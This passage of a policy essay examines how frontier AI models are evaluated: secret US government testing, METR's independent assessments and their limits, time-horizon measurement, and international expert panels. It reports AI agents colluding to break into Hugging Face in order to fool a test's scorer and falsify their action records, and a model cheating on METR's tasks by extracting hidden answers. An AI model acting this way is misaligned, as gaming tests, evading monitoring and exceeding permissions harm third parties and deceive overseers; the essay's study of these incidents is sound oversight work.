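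Still, "about 8 months" was a defensible summary, and CAISI published enough to show what it depended on. Readers could dispute the weights or compare the figure with AISI's. The main exception was PortBench, because CAISI built that test itself and kept its tasks private, which also kept them out of training data.

### How American testing became secret

Within six weeks, the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026).

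In the same month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, explains how it works. National security officials draw up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they first release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Director of the NSA helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it.

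Classifying the tests is easy to defend. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help hackers. But the administration kept the procedure secret too. On 7 August, Tucker (2026) described a process that could influence how companies develop and use AI, though many of its details remained confidential, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month but still had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News.

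The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused in writing to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of those documents may contain secrets, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which official makes a decision, how a company can appeal, or what happens if a company declines to take part. Citizens need those facts to judge whether the process is fair, even if they never see a score.

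The secrecy also makes it hard to know how voluntary the arrangement is. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he calls officials' handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". He does not name the models or describe the test results behind those decisions, so the public can't tell whether a developer received a well-founded warning or an arbitrary order.

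Meanwhile, CAISI had lost much of its standing. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

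Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Its supporters argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. But more influence inside the White House would not necessarily make the centre more credible outside it. When CAISI published its scores, readers could tell if a minister exaggerated them. They could not do so if the White House received the results privately and then described them in public, even if the staff were honest.

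### Who checks the NSA?

Liu's main objection to the executive order is that the NSA both helps write the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside expert can catch its errors. Such errors are fairly common in ordinary testing. AISI's Zero Energy range had a setup mistake that gave models a head start, which outsiders know about because AISI told them. If a classified test had a similar mistake, the officials best placed to notice it would be the ones who made it, and it could put a harmless model under extra scrutiny or let a dangerous one through.

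She proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that work under long-term government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists proposal names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. They would assess the models, and officials with security clearances would keep the final decision. The government already does something similar when it buys cloud computing through the FedRAMP programme.

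This would be an improvement, because a second group of experts could rerun the tests and object to a weak threshold without making anything public. The centres also don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. But they rely on government contracts, and the Defense Department, which would appoint them under the proposal, is also the NSA's parent, so a centre might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its test was badly designed. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add work and cost but considers this manageable. The whole examination could last at most 30 days, so the centres would probably have to check the tests and the threshold in advance, not as each model arrives.

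She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital network or power company that the government turns down currently cannot find out why. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about any model's abilities, so the usual argument for secrecy barely applies.

The administration has defended its approach mainly by appealing to security and American leadership. It justified testing models before Britain did by saying that the companies are American. After the encryption announcement, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the President's AI task force, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security and commercial leadership. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but replied that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science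 advisers. Security and American leadership are reasons for the government to test models, but not for the same agency to help write the standard and apply it alone.

The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also described a request to pause, which he attributed to the administration, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies know what the agency asked of them, but readers have to choose between anonymous sources and an agency whose records they cannot see. An outside assessor with clearance could at least tell Congress which account was right.

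## The case for independent evaluators who publish

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that the company's models were already improving at about twice their earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR, but she wrote in a personal capacity and had seen only the public version of the report.

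METR's estimate does not rule out Anthropic's wording. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the low end of the range at about 1.3 times the earlier rate, below the doubling that the threshold requires. But investors and officials could now compare the company's account with one from outsiders who had examined its internal evidence.

Groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, appeal mainly because they can contradict a developer in public and don't answer to a minister. The Trump administration could stop CAISI's reports on leading models because CAISI is part of the government. METR is outside the government, and it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. When METR updated its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions and explained how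 they differed, so readers could check whether the criticism had softened.

An outside group can also run the same tests on every company's models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. But Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies. A company that expects a public ranking has a reason to share less, so an evaluator may have to choose between ranking companies and learning what goes on inside them.

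### How limited access weakens a conclusion

Charnock and colleagues say evaluators need three things from a developer: access to the model, information about it, and time. A shortage of each weakens a conclusion in a different way.

| Limit | What evaluators cannot do | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | Test the model without the public product's safeguards and usage limits | It comes too late to prevent a bad release, and safeguards may hide what the model can do |
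| "Black-box" access: prompts and replies only | Train the model further or look at its internal workings | A failure may mean only that nobody found the right prompt |
| Little information about training | Find out which dangerous subjects the model has studied | The tests may miss its strongest abilities |
| Little information about the developer's own tests | Work out why their results differ from the company's | Readers cannot tell whose result to believe |
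| A week or so | Build new tests or repeat runs that went wrong | Evaluators find obvious dangers and can say little about the rest |

The model that failed all ten attempts in the earlier example could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. An evaluator with "grey-box" access can see some of the model's internal workings. If the task had a short answer, she could look up the probability the model gave to the right one instead of estimating it from ten tries. She could also train the model on similar tasks to see whether it had a hidden ability. With black-box access she can do neither. If the developer has also withheld the model's written reasoning and a version without safeguards, she may not know whether the ten failures were refusals.

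"White-box" access lets evaluators examine all of a model's internal workings and look for abilities that no prompt has brought out. Better access, including more time for testing, can also make a model look less dangerous, because testers can find mistakes that inflated its score.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4. METR's standard measurement alone takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. During longer access, however, a developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

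The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access only for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. If evaluators published the level of access beside each result, a minister could see how closely they had been able to examine the model.

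Developers have real reasons to hesitate. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Among evaluators, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation.

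### Who can edit the report

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to publish what it finds. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

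METR's agreement with Anthropic that autumn gave readers more protection. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

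Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous material they cannot see. This puts them in a similar position to someone listening to the NSA. They do at least know how much is missing, because METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR stated that, apart from what it noted, the four companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

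Evaluators have begun to write common rules. METR (2026) helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. Common terms would be especially useful for publication rights, because an evaluator that insists on disclosing redactions can lose the work to one that doesn't.

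### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to carry one out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed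 to the misbehaviour.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back twice and supplied more data each time, and the team substantially revised its report. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project. It was the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

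About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. In July, The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to their test.

The evidence for this is good. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Their private reasoning supports the same explanation, and they showed little interest in disguising that reasoning, even though they worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions. The difference matters for test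 design because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Many joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The investigators could not check several things that a regulator would want to know:

- **The main model.** An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either, so nobody could test how it would behave in a slightly different situation.
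- **The wider pattern.** The agreement excluded the training that produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- **The completeness of the record.** The team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests, but a better fake would have been harder to find.
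- **The analysis.** The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The team could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The team also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this had affected some of its judgement calls, although it stood by its conclusions.

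Some readers objected to calling such a report independent. The objection is fair about the report's scope, which left out some of the most important questions. It is weaker against the finding on motive, because the investigators corrected the common account of the break-in and told readers who had chosen the questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls their work a "third-party assessment" that informed its own analysis. A hurried reader could take that to mean METR had approved the company's account, but the team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it.

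### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task.

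The calculation resembles the one CAISI used to compare Chinese and American models, except that METR uses human working time as the measure of a task's difficulty. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, this is 50%. Setting it to 80% gives *t* = *h* × e^(−1.39/β). For example, if β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The shorter figure, which METR also publishes, is more useful to a manager who needs reliable work.

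Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By then METR was running out of long tasks, as only 5 of the 228 in its set took people 16 hours or more.

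A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. It is often misread as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in 16 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well.

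The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon also causes confusion. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would find the model unreliable if its work resembled the tasks with mixed results, and useless if its work resembled the tasks the model always failed.

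METR has tried to correct these misunderstandings. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty, and the note's writer admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR has also corrected its own work. In January METR (2026) recalculated the figures for 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old ranges. It fixed a statistical mistake in March, and in May it added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

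Because METR publishes its data and code, outsiders can find problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against treating every doubling as an equal step.

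The overall trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A reported ten hours might be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. A minister can reasonably cite the growth, but should be wary of quoting a model's horizon to the nearest hour.

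GPT-5.6 Sol created a bigger problem because it cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and METR's result depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
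| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published the results in all three rows and said that none was a robust measurement, though a critic of AI could have chosen the last for a headline and OpenAI could have preferred the first. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test had not given a robust measurement, it had to base that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

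*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and put the doubling time in the earlier chart at four months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Readers could not have seen this weakness from a single figure in hours.

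### The burden of proof

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that even honest and competent evaluations do harm. They argue that an evaluation makes the world safer only if a bad result stops a company from doing something, and few laws require that. They also argue that testing takes money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such laws, and that companies gain credibility by working with outside evaluators.

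They also object to where testing places the burden of proof. Experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so a company should have to show its work is safe before continuing. At present, it can continue until someone else demonstrates a danger. Evaluators admit they cannot certify a model as safe, but the public may take their failure to find a danger as reassurance.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lends this some support. METR took OpenAI's detection and reporting of the model's misbehaviour as a good sign, citing the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" among its reasons. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge, as Fortune reported. METR had warned that pre-release testing could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, but a reader looking for reassurance could easily have noticed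 only the good sign.

Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist, and they point to the duties that European and Californian law now places on developers. They add that people who want a new law in a democracy usually have to persuade everyone else that it is necessary, and that evidence of dangerous abilities helps them. METR makes a similar case for its own arrangements. It supports trying out methods of outside evaluation now, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

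These replies are stronger against the claim that evaluations are useless than against the complaint about the burden of proof. A test can help bring about a law that makes companies prove their safety, but until such a law exists, the company still decides how to respond to the result. If the campaigners get their law, somebody would have to judge the companies' proof, which would be much the same work as the evaluators do.

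### Testing a model and judging a company's evidence

The work of independent evaluators includes two jobs, which Buck calls fact generation and evidence analysis. METR generates facts when it measures a model's time horizon. It analyses evidence when it reads a developer's risk report and decides whether the argument holds. Buck finds it odd that people so often treat them as one activity, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. Finding weaknesses in a model takes different skills from weighing a long argument about risk, where most of the facts will probably come from the developer.

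The burden of proof also differs. In a capability test, the evaluator has to find the danger, and a failure to find it favours the company, whereas in a review the company has to make its case. To criticise Anthropic's February report, METR only had to find a gap in the company's argument, not show that the risk was high. Reviews are therefore closer to what the campaigners want, though METR could not stop anything after reaching its verdict.

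Reviewers still have to decide what to assume when a company won't share its evidence. If they make their best guess, a company with something to hide is better off keeping quiet. If they assume the worst, their ratings become less accurate and easier to dismiss. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rated companies' safety practices. It initially gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. He thinks assuming the worst may still be worth trying. A regulator could do this more easily, because a company can ignore a non-profit's low score but can't ignore a refusal to let it release a model.

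## The case for a standing panel of experts

A minister who consults only one evaluator hears only that evaluator's interpretation of the evidence. A standing panel would have to consider more. For example, it would have to read both February 2026 studies of novices and biology, explain why the laboratory and computer results differ, and decide how much weight to give each. It would then give every government the same answer at the same time.

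A panel does what Buck calls evidence analysis, so it can work without access to unreleased models. If its members come from many countries, no single government can easily stop its reports the way the Trump administration stopped CAISI's. A panel also serves countries that have no testing institute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created, noted in its first report that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It added that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

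The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988.

### How the IPCC reaches an agreed text

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and, along with observer organisations, nominate experts to write it. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists the governments elect, then picks the authors, whom the IPCC does not pay. For the sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, the Bureau chose 721 people from more than 2,800 nominees.

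Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a draft of the short "summary for policymakers". Governments comment again on the final draft of that summary. Review editors check that the authors have considered every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. The sixth assessment's volume on physical climate science had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 comments.

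The authors also follow common rules for expressing uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can put a probability on a result, they describe that probability in words with fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
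| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of the ranges overlap, so a reader who sees "likely" knows the lowest probability the authors have in mind but not the highest. Readers sometimes misinterpret the words, but anyone can look up the definitions.

Confidence differs from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. The phrase "could not rule out" blurs the two. An IPCC author summarising the laboratory trial might write that mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help with hands-on virology (low confidence). The rating would be low because the finding rests on one trial with few successes. A minister who saw the rating would know that the finding could easily change.

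In the last, political step, delegates from the IPCC's member governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. Authors attend and can reject changes that contradict the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as a way to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, but notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

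A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. But because approval needs consensus, a determined government can block a sentence until the others agree to weaken or drop it.

### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary from Working Group III, the part of the IPCC that assesses ways to cut emissions. The draft contained charts that sorted countries by income and showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen fast and nearly caught up with those of rich countries. The delegates could not agree on the charts, so they removed them, along with much of the text on international cooperation. The full chapters and a longer technical summary kept the material.

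Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that some governments had rejected any text that might weaken their position in climate negotiations. He suggested that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. David Victor and two fellow contributors to the report argued in the journal *Science* that July that the cuts had removed information policymakers needed about where emissions were growing. They wanted researchers to develop better ways of grouping countries.

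Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, defended the objectors in the same issue. They argued that no way of presenting such data is politically neutral. The 1992 climate treaty gave developed and developing countries different duties, and in 2014 negotiators disagreed over whether the next agreement should keep that division. A chart sorted by current income could look like an argument for replacing it. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx likened scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators, and defended the approval session as a place where scientists and governments could learn from each other.

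The delegates had a fair objection to showing only one grouping, but removing it left readers of the summary with none. The summary could have shown emissions by income, per person and over the past century, so readers could see how the results differed. The authors could reject false statements, but that power didn't help because nobody had proposed any. Each government could exercise its discretion over interpretation simply by refusing to agree.

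A similar session on dangerous AI capabilities would probably have the same problem. CAISI's estimate that a leading Chinese model was eight months behind the American frontier depended on how CAISI weighted its tests. Chinese delegates could raise technical objections to those weights, and American delegates could raise technical objections to any alternative.

### Two panels for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both borrow from the IPCC, but neither gives governments control over the text.

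| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Scope | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Authors | Hundreds for each assessment | Over 100 contributing experts | 40 members with three-year terms |
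| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | About a year |

For the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the report's secretariat sits inside AISI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This could become awkward, because the next edition may have to assess AISI's tests, including the ones in July 2026 that released agents onto the internet, with help from AISI's staff.

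The UN panel has stricter rules on membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, bars UN employees and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General recommended the 40 members from over 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

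Governments disagreed about how much independence to allow the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. They settled on a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. Keeping technology companies at a distance had much wider support, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Those members may understand the tests better than most of their colleagues, but the panel also has to judge what such firms publish.

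The United States objected to the panel anyway. The Inquirer quotes an American representative, Lovelace, as saying that the country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also criticised the way the UN chose the members. But the panel takes no authority from governments, since it cannot set rules or even recommend them. Its two American and two Chinese members speak for themselves, so neither government has to stand by what they sign. Under the IPCC's rules, American delegates would have had to argue over the text in person, and might then have felt bound by it.

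Independence still seems the better choice for findings on dangerous capabilities. A line-by-line approval session would give the two countries that build nearly all the leading models a veto over unwelcome comparisons. It would also delay findings that go out of date quickly.

The two panels treat test results differently. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* presented what models could do in tests alongside evidence of what attackers were doing. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI, mostly to scale up the preparation of attacks, but that AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks entirely by themselves. That conclusion depends on knowing who uses the models and for what, which a single test score can't show.

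The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to cover children's rights, jobs, farming and minority languages as well as security. The most detailed account of dangerous capabilities in its July report is a two-page box on hacking. On CyberGym, a test in which models try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for security bugs, they fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel called this a 1,000% surge, although its figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that the panel, which published four months after its first meeting, checked its work in a hurry. The box also lacks some figures a security official would want, such as how many attempts the discoveries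 took and how many false alarms the models raised.

The panel was more useful in explaining why test results deserve caution. It wrote that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. It also argued that evaluators should test the whole system people will use, including its tools, safeguards and setting, not just the model. By that standard, AISI's Zero Energy result covers only part of what a minister needs to know.

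The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The warning is sensible, but agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

### Glyphosate and the meaning of "probably"

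A panel can choose its words carefully and still be misunderstood. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its 17 experts found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence of ways the chemical might cause cancer.

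IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer under some circumstances, not by how likely they are to do so at the doses people normally encounter. Given equally strong evidence, a chemical would get the same label whether heavy exposure raised someone's lifetime chance of a cancer from 2% to 2.1% or from 2% to 20%. Later in 2015 IARC put red meat in the same category as glyphosate, and processed meat in the highest category, along with tobacco. Putting processed meat with tobacco reflected similarly convincing evidence that both can cause cancer, and did not mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

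Readers could easily take "probably carcinogenic" as a statement about a gardener's chance of getting cancer. In 2017 California added glyphosate to its official list of substances that cause cancer, because state law relies on IARC's classifications. Lawyers for people with cancer cited the classification in court. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought the weedkiller's maker, Monsanto, agreed to pay more than $10 billion to settle claims, though the courts had also heard plenty of other evidence.

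In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts from the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. This is compatible with the World Health Organization's apparently contradictory finding 14 months earlier, because a substance that can cause cancer at a high dose may do no measurable harm in the traces left on food.

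The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute, however. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, so it disagreed with IARC on the same question. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while the European authority also used companies' unpublished studies and focused on glyphosate itself. Defending IARC by saying that it only identified a hazard leaves out this disagreement.

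An AI panel could easily cause the same confusion. If it reported that AI models can break into a company network, many people would take this as a forecast. The panel could make this misreading less likely by stating, in the same sentence, the test conditions and who can currently access the model.

The panel may not always have those facts. If it relies on published work, as IARC does, it will see plenty of test scores but little of the secret intelligence about who wants to use the models and how, so it can say much more about hazards than about risks. Members with security clearances could see more, but they would have to ask readers to trust conclusions they could not explain.

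### Can a panel keep up?

A panel could spend a year assessing glyphosate, which has been on sale since the 1970s, without the product changing in that time. AI models change much faster. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) records that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol 75 days later, on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and its next major models 48 days later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 for the panel's next annual report, ten months after the first. At those rates, each company would release four to six more models between the two reports, and about 30 to 50 over an IPCC cycle of six or seven years.

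Two intervals are a small sample, and many releases change little, so a better test is how long a panel's findings stay true. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks entirely by themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing the individual steps. A minister who read the February finding in August as a statement of what AI could do would have been badly misinformed. The finding might still have held for criminals, since no criminal had launched the July attack.

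Other findings last longer because they do not depend on any one model. These include Bengio and colleagues' warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the UN panel's point about who designs the tests.

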